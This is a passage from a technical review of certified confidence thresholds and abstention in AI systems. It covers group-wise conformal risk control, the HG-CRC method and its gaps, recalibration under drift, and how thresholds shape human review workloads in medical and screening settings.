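The number of categories affects only z, the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of δ/J in the tail. The value of z rises from 1.64 for one category to 3.09 for fifty. Because the margin is in the denominator of a squared fraction, cutting it from five percentage points to one multiplies the requirement by at least 25.

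A stricter threshold can therefore greatly reduce the amount of labelling needed. Lowering a category's error rate from 9% to 5% makes the category far easier to certify, although the system answers fewer of its questions. When each category has an 80% chance of passing, about ten of the fifty will fail, and the chance that all fifty pass is about one in 70,000.

Priye and colleagues measured how much coverage their system could certify in four tasks with a 10% error limit.

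| Task | Coverage with one group | Number of separate groups | Coverage with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing software functions to call | 17% | 4 | 9% |
| Blocking toxic comments | 97% | 5 | 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 52% | 7 | 46% |
| Recommending films | 32% | 18 | 4% |

Dividing the questions into groups can increase coverage. With a 20% error limit, the film system could certify 65% of its recommendations as one group, 79% as two groups and 47% as 18. Separate thresholds helped with two groups, but with 18, most groups had too little data.

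### Merging categories

Suppose four categories each have 80 released calibration answers and a true error rate of 1%, and the operator wants a joint guarantee that none exceeds 5%. Each category would need 86 answers without a mistake, so none can pass. If the operator merges them into two pairs, each pair has 160 answers and can pass with up to two mistakes, so it has a 78% chance of passing. The guarantee would cover only each pair's average, so a pair whose categories have error rates of 1% and 7% could also meet the limit.

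With many categories there are far too many possible merges to try them all. Priye and colleagues fix the number of merged groups in advance, sort the categories by estimated error rate and merge only neighbours in that order. They score each possible group by the share of all questions it would answer, multiplied by its chance of a certificate. Let w(a, b) be the best score for a group made of categories a to b. The best total for dividing the first b categories into j groups is

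$$D(j,b)=\max_{a}\bigl[D(j-1,a-1)+w(a,b)\bigr].$$

For each possible start of the last group, the program looks up the best way to group the categories before that point. This method, called dynamic programming, finds the highest-scoring grouping for that order of categories without listing every grouping.

In simulations, Priye and colleagues compared these merges with a simple rule that cuts the same list into groups of similar size. When the program was given the true error rates and volumes, optimised merging raised coverage by an average of 15.7 percentage points. When it estimated them from planning data, the average gain was 0.5 points and the median was zero. With 500 categories, coverage fell by 6.6 points.

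The winner's curse probably explains much of the lost gain again, since the program picks the grouping with the best estimates. Errors in the order also contributed. Average coverage was 24.9% when sorting by estimated error rate and 28.2% when sorting at random.

Priye and colleagues recovered part of the gain by building eight candidate groupings on half of the planning data and choosing among them on the other half. They then certified the thresholds on a third set of labelled questions. In a comparison on a fixed pool of candidates, the method reduced the average overestimate of coverage from 34 percentage points to 5. In separate simulations, it raised coverage by 6.0 percentage points over groups of similar size cut from the sorted list, but by only 2.1 points over those cut from a randomly ordered list, with a median gain of zero. The simulated gain almost disappeared when the confidence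 score was weak. On three sets of requests to automated assistants, the method beat the sorted groups in 59 of 60 comparisons, with average gains from 0.5 to 21 percentage points.

The operator can also divide the failure probability unevenly, as long as it fixes the shares before certification and they add up to no more than the total. Suppose one of 20 categories can supply only 90 released answers. It cannot pass at a 5% limit with an equal share of 0.25%, but it can with a share of 1% if none of the answers is wrong. The other 19 categories then need 121 answers each instead of 117. In the simulations, the best uneven split raised coverage by 0.038 when the true error rates were known and by 0.011 when the program estimated them. Shrinkage may steady the estimates used for planning, but a certificate still requires new labelled answers.

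Merging by error rate can combine unrelated subjects. One of the request datasets sorts its questions into 18 scenarios. When Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within a scenario, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six of the 18 scenarios had a certified group. A hospital that has promised an error limit for paediatrics cannot keep that promise by merging paediatrics with dermatology, so it should decide which merges are acceptable before looking at the error rates.

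### HG-CRC: falling back to broader categories

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* proposes a method, HG-CRC, that keeps small categories and falls back to broader ones when necessary. It works as follows:

1. The operator arranges the categories in a tree. All questions are at the top, subjects are below that, and levels of difficulty within each subject are at the bottom. Each point in the tree is called a node.
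2. The operator removes nodes with fewer than 30 calibration questions and divides the failure probability equally among the rest.
3. Starting at the bottom, the program looks for the most generous threshold at each node that keeps the exact upper bound on the error rate within the limit. If it finds one, it certifies the node.
4. It sets aside the calibration questions that the certified nodes answer, then calibrates the next level up on the remaining questions.
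5. For a new question, the system first tries the most specific certified node. If the confidence score is below that node's threshold, the system tries the next certified node up, and it abstains if none accepts the answer.

Step 4 is necessary because the lower nodes tend to answer the easier questions. Suppose a subject has 1,000 questions and the model gets 60 wrong. If the lower nodes answer 600 of them with 12 mistakes, the other 400 contain 48 mistakes, an error rate of 12% instead of 6%. A threshold based on all 1,000 questions would be too lenient for the remaining 400.

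The minimum of 30 questions is too low for most trees. With five nodes, a 10% error limit and a 5% failure probability, a node needs at least 44 released answers to be certified. A node with fewer uses up a share of the failure probability but cannot be certified.

The researchers tested three small open models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with a 10% error limit. They randomly split the data into calibration and test halves 500 times. ARC has no subject labels, so the only real categories were three levels of difficulty.

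| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, HG-CRC | Error rate, one threshold | Error rate, HG-CRC | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

HG-CRC reduced coverage by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. Their error rates were about a fifth of the limit, so the method was far stricter than the operator required.

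On MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong and answered almost nothing under any certified threshold. Llama answered 9.1% of them with a single threshold and about 2.7% with HG-CRC, and even then its worst group exceeded the limit by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

Separate thresholds have the clearest advantage when the mix of questions changes. In another ARC experiment, a third of the calibration questions and half of the test questions were hard. With a single threshold, the overall error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, but without the tree, the figures were 0%, 0% and 11%.

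The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so adding hard questions meant adding low-confidence ones. When they used another model's confidence instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

Most of HG-CRC's apparent advantage comes from answering fewer questions. The researchers set a single threshold to match HG-CRC's coverage and measured how often the worst difficulty group exceeded the limit. Without a change in the mix, the rates were nearly identical, at 1.0% for both methods with Qwen and 2.0% against 2.2% with Llama. HG-CRC did better only for Gemma under the changed mix (5.4% against 8.6%). The otherwise similar results may be partly due to the choice of groups, since bands of the model's own confidence add little information to the score. Grouping questions by subject, such as cardiology or paediatrics, would be a better test. HG-CRC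 still has a practical advantage because it finds a cautious setting by itself, while the matched threshold relied on knowing HG-CRC's coverage.

### Gaps in the HG-CRC guarantee

At each node, HG-CRC tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes. It divides the failure probability among the nodes but not among the thresholds, and it does not stop at the first threshold that fails. The printed CIC algorithm in the previous section has the same flaw. The proof for HG-CRC does not fix this, because the proof takes a bound that is valid for a threshold fixed in advance and applies it to one chosen from 100.

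The single-threshold results are consistent with this problem. The error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the stated failure probability was 5%. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration set, but an exact bound is valid at any sample size. Some of the excess could be due to chance, because the error rate measured on a test half can exceed the limit even when the true rate doesn't. HG-CRC's own error rates were too far below the limit to settle the question.

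Testing the thresholds in a fixed order would fix the flaw and keep the minimum at 44 answers per node. Dividing the failure probability among all 500 combinations of node and threshold would raise the minimum to 88. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its software also searched the full list of thresholds, and that its final results use a fixed order.

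A second gap is that the researchers mainly tested a version with a weaker proof. The stronger proof requires separate calibration questions for each level of the tree, but the tested version uses the same questions to set the lower thresholds and to calibrate the nodes above them. Its proof adds an allowance for each node to the failure probability. The allowance averages less than 0.5 percentage points, which would raise a 5% failure probability to at most 7.5% with five nodes. But on ARC it reached 34 points in the worst case, which makes the guarantee meaningless. Using separate questions reduced coverage on ARC by only 0.6 to 5.5 points.

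Even with both gaps closed, HG-CRC would not guarantee the error rate of each category as a whole. Each certificate covers only the answers released at one node, and an answer that fails the cardiology threshold can still pass the general one. Suppose the general node releases 200 leftover answers, of which 50 are about cardiology. If 10 of those 50 are wrong and 6 of the other 150 are wrong, the node's error rate is 8%, within a 10% limit, but 20% of its cardiology answers are wrong. An operator who has promised a limit for cardiology has to abstain when the cardiology threshold rejects an answer.

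### Conformal labelling within each group

A guarantee on the average error rate can also hold while the error rate in one category exceeds the target. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* uses conformal labelling, a form of conformal selection, to decide which of a model's answers to accept as dataset labels. With Qwen3-32B on MMLU and a target error rate of 10%, the overall error rate stayed within the target, but the rate for machine learning questions exceeded it.

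The group-wise version divides the calibration and new questions by subject and runs the procedure separately for each subject. In the experiment, this brought the error rates for all three subjects shown within the target. The operator need not divide a failure probability among the groups, because the method guarantees only that each group's error rate will meet the target on average.

Even with that guarantee, many categories can exceed the target at any one time. With 100 calibration questions drawn from all of MMLU, the error rate was above the 10% target in 46% of runs, and one run in ten reached about 13.9% or more. If 20 categories behaved the same way, about nine would be over the target after a typical calibration. With 1,000 calibration questions, about half the runs still exceeded the target, but by smaller amounts, with one run in ten reaching about 11.4%.

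### When the calibration data mislead

Clustered questions weaken these certificates, as they do the error bars for a single category. Gurram found that errors clustered within receipts, which roughly halved the information in the data. Correcting for this clustering reduced certified coverage from 17.1% to 14.0%. Treating each receipt as a single unit, which fits the data best, reduced average coverage to 6.0%, and the method certified nothing in 19 of 40 splits.

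The effect can be larger when a calibration set contains several answers to the same problem. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) had an average of 4.74 answers per problem, with a correlation of 0.45 between their errors. By the standard formula, the sample counts for less by a factor of about

$$1+(4.74-1)\times0.45\approx2.7,$$

so 270 answers carry about as much information as 100 independent ones.

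Labelling errors can make a threshold too strict or too generous. In the HG-CRC experiments with a single threshold for Qwen, reversing a random 5% of the calibration labels reduced coverage from 84.9% to 56.6%, and reversing 10% reduced it to 8.5%, but the error rate stayed within the limit. Random reversals are fairly safe when most answers are right, because they turn more right answers into apparent mistakes than the other way round. A lenient grader is dangerous because it can make the threshold too generous. If it misses half of the mistakes, a true error rate of 10% looks like 5%.

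In Gurram's data, the automatic grader was too strict, and 21% of the answers it marked wrong were correct. Three people checked 149 items that the system had accepted under a 10% error limit and found only two mistakes.

Separate thresholds protect against a change in how many questions come from each category, but not against a change in the questions within a category. When the HG-CRC researchers set a threshold for Qwen on questions that another model found easy and applied it to hard ones, 23.3% of the released answers were wrong. If paediatric questions shift from common infections to rare genetic diseases, the paediatrics threshold can fail in the same way.

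Priye and colleagues tested two kinds of change in the requests sent to a virtual assistant, with a 10% error limit. In one, they raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30%, and the error rate under the old threshold rose to 24.7%. Reweighting the calibration examples to match the new mix lowered the error rate to 6.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. Those weights used the true proportions of the new mix. When the proportions were estimated instead, 13.3% of the released answers were wrong.

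In the second test, the requests stayed the same but some of the model's confident right answers became wrong, as might happen when medical guidelines change. New weights cannot help because the change does not show in the questions. When 5% of these answers became wrong, recalibrating on new labels brought the error rate back to 8.7% at 51.7% coverage. When 10% became wrong, no threshold passed.

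Changing the prompt can also make a threshold too lenient or too strict. In the HG-CRC experiments, switching to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning while keeping the old threshold raised Qwen's error rate from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibration brought it down to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. With Llama and Gemma, the same change lowered the error rate, so the old threshold withheld more answers than necessary. An operator therefore needs new labels to find the right adjustment. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also calls for recalibration. Compression reduced Gemma's certified coverage from 29.4% to 5.8%.

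### Monitoring and refitting the thresholds

Checking a sample of released answers is a slow way to detect small changes. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. When 2.5% of the confident, correct answers became wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Suppose a category's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. By the normal approximation, an operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, needs about 540 checked answers from that category. If staff check one released answer in 20, the system will have released almost 11,000 answers in the category before they have checked enough. The label-free monitor that Saeed and colleagues proposed doesn't need checked answers, but it can miss a change that affects only whether the answers are right.

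After an alarm, new labels are usually more useful than old ones. The HG-CRC paper moves Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC and compares thresholds based on ARC labels alone with thresholds based on labels from both.

| New labels | Coverage with new labels only | Coverage with old and new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

Combining the sets gave higher coverage when new labels were scarce, but the guarantee does not apply if the combined set differs from the live questions. The safe course is to abstain in the affected category until it has enough new labels.

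Those labels have to come from a random sample of all incoming questions in the category. If staff label only the answers the system withheld, they will see mostly low-confidence answers and learn little about the ones that reach users.

Each recalibration is another chance to issue a false certificate. An operator who recalibrates 20 categories every month and wants a 95% chance that all the year's certificates are correct has to divide the 5% failure probability among 240 tests. At a 5% error limit, each category then needs at least 166 released answers without a mistake every month, compared with 117 if the guarantee covers one month at a time.

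## How thresholds determine the amount of human review

Every answer a system withholds is work for someone, unless the question simply goes unanswered. Staff also have to audit a sample of the released answers, because an operator cannot otherwise tell whether the error rate has changed. For category c, let $V_c$ be the number of questions, $\kappa_c$ the coverage and $a_c$ the share of released answers that staff audit. If a withheld question takes $m_c$ minutes and an audit takes $m'_c$, the review load is

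$$\text{minutes of review}=\sum_c V_c\,\bigl[(1-\kappa_c)\,m_c+\kappa_c\,a_c\,m'_c\bigr].$$

In the earlier example with two categories of 1,000 questions, separate 5% error limits let the system answer 1,085 of the 2,000. At four minutes each, the other 915 take 61 hours. Auditing 5% of the released answers adds about 3.6 hours. The other two policies in that example lead to different loads before audits:

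| Policy | Hours in category A | Hours in category B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 5% limit overall | 6.7 | 52.4 | 59.1 |
| 5% limit in each category | 13.3 | 47.7 | 61.0 |
| Equal coverage, 5% limit overall | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Replacing the single threshold with separate ones adds only two hours of review in total, but it doubles the work for whoever reviews category A.

Small changes in coverage matter most when coverage is high. If coverage falls from 95% to 90%, people lose about 5% of their automatic answers, but the number of withheld questions doubles. Certification takes staff time too. A joint guarantee for 20 categories at a 5% limit requires at least 2,340 checked answers, or 156 hours at four minutes each, before the system saves any time.

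### Queues and specialist teams

A weekly total hides how long people wait. In the simplest queueing model, questions arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn, with review times that vary at random around an average of m minutes. If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,m.$$

With four-minute reviews, the wait is 4 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 16 minutes at 80% and 76 minutes at 95%.

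Suppose the 2,000 questions arrive every week, and each category has one specialist on duty for 50 hours. Under the separate 5% limits, the specialist for A is busy 27% of the time, and questions wait about a minute and a half. The specialist for B is busy 95% of the time, and questions wait about 82 minutes. If a slightly stricter threshold withheld another 40 questions in B, reviewing them all would take more than 50 hours and the backlog would grow every week, even though the specialist for A would be free most of the time. If both specialists could review both categories, the average wait would be under three minutes.

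Real arrivals are less even than this model assumes. If a third of B's withheld questions arrived on Monday, a reviewer with a ten-hour shift would have almost 16 hours of work. The operator could lower the threshold when the queue is long, but only to another certified one. Learn then Test can certify several thresholds at once, so the operator may switch between them as long as the questions in busy periods resemble the calibration set.

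### Savings in simulations

Most published savings come from simulations, in which researchers already have the right answers and calculate how much review a rule would have required.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to estimate whether another model's answer is right. Its only inputs are the question, the answer and, if known, the name of the model that wrote the answer. They tested it on difficult benchmark questions, and the models answering them got about half wrong. For three of those models, staff who reviewed the least certain answers first would have had to check 78% to 79% of all answers to reach 95% accuracy.

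The 95% target seems to apply only to unchecked answers, because the paper reports that reviewing answers in random order would require checking all of them. If the target covered all answers, and reviewers corrected every mistake they saw, the paper's other figures imply that checking 57% to 66% of answers would be enough. For example, the most confident 43% of GPT-5.2's answers were 88.5% accurate. Releasing them unchecked would leave errors in just under 5% of all answers, but 11.5% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. An operator comparing two reported reductions in review needs to know which target each one uses.

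Automated grading leaves even more work for people. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven open models decided whether students' answers met individual marking criteria. When at most 5% of the released grades could be wrong, only 11% to 20% of grades could be released without a teacher's check in the best runs, leaving at least 80% to review. The share also depended heavily on the kind of assignment. At a 10% limit, selecting grades by the larger models' stated confidence allowed an average of 31% to be released for short science answers but only 4% for long chemistry answers.

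Abstention helps little when confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, suggest which drugs emergency patients might stop taking. Fewer than half of its suggestions were right, and withholding the least confident decisions improved the results only marginally.

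### Using past reviews to choose the next ones

Reviewers' decisions can show which categories need more review. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, using the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of treatment, GPT-5-mini decided whether the patient had started a new "line of therapy", a stage of treatment that researchers use to choose comparable patients.

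The model's errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but 3 of the 56 errors. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of the changes but 19 of the errors. The model's stated confidence barely reflected this difference, since it was at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of decisions.

Oni and colleagues therefore estimated confidence from clinicians' earlier decisions about the same kind of change. If clinicians have checked n similar decisions by the model and reversed e of them, the estimated chance that a new one is wrong is

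$$\hat p=\frac{e+4\pi}{n+4}.$$

This is a form of shrinkage. The starting estimate π comes from how often clinicians count that kind of change as a new line, and it counts as much as four decisions. If π is 17% and clinicians have reversed one of eight similar decisions, the estimate is about 14%. The method multiplies the confidence levels for a patient's decisions to get a figure for the whole patient, so a patient with five such changes has a 47% chance of a fully correct record. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest figures first, and their decisions update the estimates and the model's instructions.

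In simulations on 100 random groups of 100 patients, clinicians reviewed patients until no more than 5% of the group had an uncorrected mistake. They had to review 44.6% of patients when the new method set the order, which was 28% less than the 62.2% required when patients were ordered by the model's stated confidence. Random order required 81.9%, and perfect knowledge of the mistakes would have required 29.8%.

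In practice, clinicians would not know when they had reached the 5% error target. If they stopped when the method's own error estimate fell to 5%, they would review a median of 56% of patients, and the true error rate would already be down to 2.1%. If they used an estimate based on stated confidence instead, they would have to review 84%. The method would spare clinicians from reviewing about 44% of patients, rather than the 55% that the main result suggests.

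### Coding cancer pathology reports

Cancer registries turn pathologists' written reports into standard codes. Several US registries required software to reach 97% accuracy before deploying it. In *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022) set a separate confidence threshold for each of five codes, choosing the lowest that reached 97% accuracy on validation data. They trained a small neural network on reports from five registries and tested it on 441,732 past reports from a sixth.

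| Code | Possible values | Share coded automatically | Accuracy of those codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the cancer | 70 | 91.1% | 96.3% |
| Exact location within the site | 326 | 36.3% | 94.8% |
| Side of the body | 7 | 88.5% | 96.2% |
| Tissue type | 639 | 27.2% | 95.8% |
| Behaviour (such as benign or malignant) | 4 | over 99% | 97.6% |

The thresholds did not transfer fully to the new registry, so accuracy missed the target for four of the five codes. For exact location, the error rate was 5.2% instead of the target 3%. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human coding. The researchers trained 1,000 versions of the network and inspected reports where all 1,000 disagreed with the human code. In every report they inspected, the human code was wrong.

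Someone still has to read any report that lacks one or more of its five codes, so the code with the lowest coverage limits the time saved. The system withheld the tissue type for 72.8% of reports, so people would have to read at least that share. At the paper's estimate of two minutes per report, the work would fall from about 14,700 hours to about 10,700 at best, even though the software supplied about nine in ten site codes.

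An accuracy target can conflict with a staffing limit. In 2018 the main US cancer registry programme covered about 30% of the country's cases. Hengartner, Cuellar and colleagues (2018) noted in *CAT* that if the programme covered every case with the same staff, people could read at most 30% of the reports. Their software matched the 95% accuracy of human coders only when it left half of the reports to people. It could code about 20% of reports with 99% accuracy, or about 30% if it also declined every cancer site with too few training examples. Under that rule, staff always code rare cancers, regardless of the software's confidence.

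### Breast screening

The strongest measured evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden in which AI risk ratings determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist in MASAI read each examination that the software rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read each one it rated as high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

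Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the latest trial results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial included 105,915 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut radiologists' reading by 44%.

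The saving in readings follows almost entirely from the rule. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so the average was 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a cut of 45%. A rule that always keeps one radiologist can save at most half of the readings. The trial sorted examinations by risk score and did not set separate thresholds by age or breast density. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the gain in sensitivity was still consistent across ages and breast densities.

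Savings differed in other programmes. Routine use in Denmark reduced reading by 33.5%, while a Danish simulation estimated a reduction of 62.6%. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* did not average such results, because the operator determines the saving by choosing the threshold. The saving also depended on the settings in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study. Its main workflow could save up to 31% of reading without recalling more women, and other settings could save more.

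CoDoC, a system Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learned from past cases which scores from a diagnostic AI were more reliable than clinicians' judgment, and sent the remaining cases to clinicians. On past UK mammograms, it reduced clinicians' workload by 66% and false alarms by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers. Because the test was retrospective, it does not show how clinicians would have worked with CoDoC.

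### Chest X-rays and other radiology cases

Software that misses very few abnormal chest X-rays can still be wrong about a much larger share of the X-rays it reports as normal. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues estimated what would happen if a commercial tool reported normal X-rays without a radiologist. They used 1,529 past images from Danish hospitals, of which 1,100 were abnormal. The tool flagged 1,090 of the abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would therefore have released 130 reports, or 8.5% of the total, and 10 of those would have been wrong, a selective risk of 7.7%. This is much higher than the 0.9% of abnormal images the tool missed, partly because most patients in this group had an abnormal X-ray.

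RadLE 2.0, a benchmark from Ashoka University in India, tests whether general AI models leave radiology cases to a person when they should. For each of 200 cases, sixteen models either gave a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists'. Open-weight and specialised medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

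Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on the benchmark's handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it passes uncertain cases to specialists. A hospital planning its staffing would need those three results separately, because a model could get the same score by answering many cases fairly well or few cases very well. The hospital would also need results for ordinary cases. The first version of the test used deliberately complex ones, on which Gemini 3.0 Pro was right 51% of the time and certified radiologists 83%, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

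### Sending review where it can correct most

When staff cannot review every doubtful answer, the obvious policy is to start with those most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste time on errors the reviewer is unable to fix. They rank answers by

$$\frac{\text{chance of being wrong}\times\text{ease of repair}\times\text{severity}}{\text{cost of review}}.$$

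If an answer has a 60% chance of containing a wrong number, and a reviewer can correct that number from the source table, the answer scores 0.60 × 1 × 1 = 0.60. An answer with a 90% chance of overstating how widely a finding applies has a lower score, 0.90 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16, because the source may not show the right wording.

One test compared ranking answers by risk with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed time to review 144. Both methods filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the answers chosen by review value and only 43 of those chosen by risk.

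However, the new ranking left more severe errors unreviewed. In the run that the paper breaks down by error type, it left all 60 overstated claims unchecked. The researchers created the errors and assigned the repair scores themselves, and they gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer that a reviewer could not correct. In a hospital, blocking a dangerous answer is valuable even if nobody can immediately supply the right one, so this ranking suits routine corrections better than safety checks.

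The same reasoning applies to dividing reviewers' time between categories. In the two-category example, the withheld answers would have been right 80% of the time in A and 72% in B. If reviewers are right 95% of the time and check 15 questions an hour, each hour of review prevents 2.3 errors in A and 3.5 in B, compared with releasing the model's answers. But if questions in B take eight minutes instead of four, an hour spent on B prevents only 1.7 errors, and A becomes the better use of time.

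Review is also worth less if the reviewers are no more accurate than the model. The treatment-line simulation treated every clinician's decision as correct, which may not hold for matters of judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five language models labelled teachers' messages by topic and purpose. An education expert then compared the labels without knowing their source. Where the expert had a preference, it was for the human labels 51.5% of the time, a difference from an even split that is well within chance. This was one expert's view of a subjective task, but it shows why an operator should measure reviewers' accuracy in each category before paying for more review.

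### How to count the work saved in literature screening

A dispute in 2026 concerned what counts as saved work. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which try to find every relevant study on a question, may have to screen thousands of titles and abstracts. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) had three small models rate each record from 0 to 100 and excluded a record if at least two of them rated it below 50. They defined the workload saving as the share of all records that the models correctly excluded. Across three past reviews, this saving ranged from 66% to 91%.

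Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening*, object that a team running a new review does not know which exclusions are correct. Compared with the original reviewers' decisions on titles and abstracts, the models missed 6% to 10% of the eligible records. A team that cannot accept that risk has to check the excluded records as well, and the saving disappears. Lai and colleagues propose subtracting this work. If setup takes negligible time and every check takes equally long, their measure becomes

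$$\text{saving}=(1-q)\times\text{share of records excluded},$$

where q is the share of excluded records that people check, like the audit share in the review-load formula. If the models exclude 9,000 of 10,000 records, the saving is 90% with no checks, 81% with a 10% check and zero if people check everything.

The original result is stronger than this criticism may suggest. The combined models kept every study that the original reviewers accepted after reading the full text, so the records the models missed would not have entered the final reviews. But a new team cannot count on the same result, and requiring near-perfect recall can greatly reduce the time saved. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* estimated that the models would save more than eight weeks of work when they found 72% of eligible papers, but about one week when they found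 99%.

A single threshold of 50 also did not suit every model and review. The best threshold for Llama 3.1 8B was 65 for the review of vaccine literacy, 97 for the one on antibiotic-resistant bacteria and 55 for the one on vitamins and COVID-19. These values were calculated afterwards from the correct decisions, so a team starting a new review would have to label a sample of its own records to find the right setting.

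Lai and colleagues recommend choosing q before running the models and warn that a 10% check does not by itself show that the other exclusions are safe. Suppose a team checks 900 of the 9,000 excluded records and finds no eligible study. The exact bound used for certified thresholds still allows up to 0.33% of the excluded records to be eligible, or about 27 of the 8,100 unchecked records. The COVID-19 review had only 72 eligible records at this stage, so an audit of that size could find nothing and still miss a large share of them.

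## How people decide when the system abstains

Most simulations of selective answering assume that when the system abstains, people decide as they would have without it. Let κ be coverage, r the selective risk and h the accuracy of the people who handle the withheld cases. The expected accuracy of the system and its reviewers together is

$$\kappa(1-r)+(1-\kappa)\,h.$$

Researchers usually estimate h from decisions that people made before the system existed. This estimate can be wrong because the cases on which the system abstains may be harder than those earlier cases, and because people may decide differently once they know it has abstained.

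### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether an abstention changes people's decisions. Their preregistered experiment involved 259 clinicians from nine US states and used 45 written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own standard treatment, and a patient can have several of them or none, so every case required three separate decisions.

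Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, a model gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. Three of these six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the notice "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful predictions, but still saw the rest. They had to confirm beforehand that a deferral was no evidence either way about the patient. The results below cover only the decisions for which the model's prediction was potentially harmful.

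| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Did not give a treatment the patient needed (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians who saw the notice left out 42 of every 100 needed treatments, 11 more than without AI, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

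They offer two explanations but tested neither. Clinicians may have taken the notice as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the earlier check. Or the causes the model did score may have come to mind more easily. If a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia and the model scores only heart failure, a clinician may prescribe the diuretic and overlook the antibiotic.

Withholding these predictions restored five of the 12 percentage points of treatment accuracy that clinicians had lost, whereas a simulation would have predicted full recovery. However, the remaining gap (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues report a similar pattern for diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome. The evidence against the usual assumption of full recovery is therefore clearer for the kind of error than for overall accuracy. Clinicians always saw the cases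 without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any change from that baseline.

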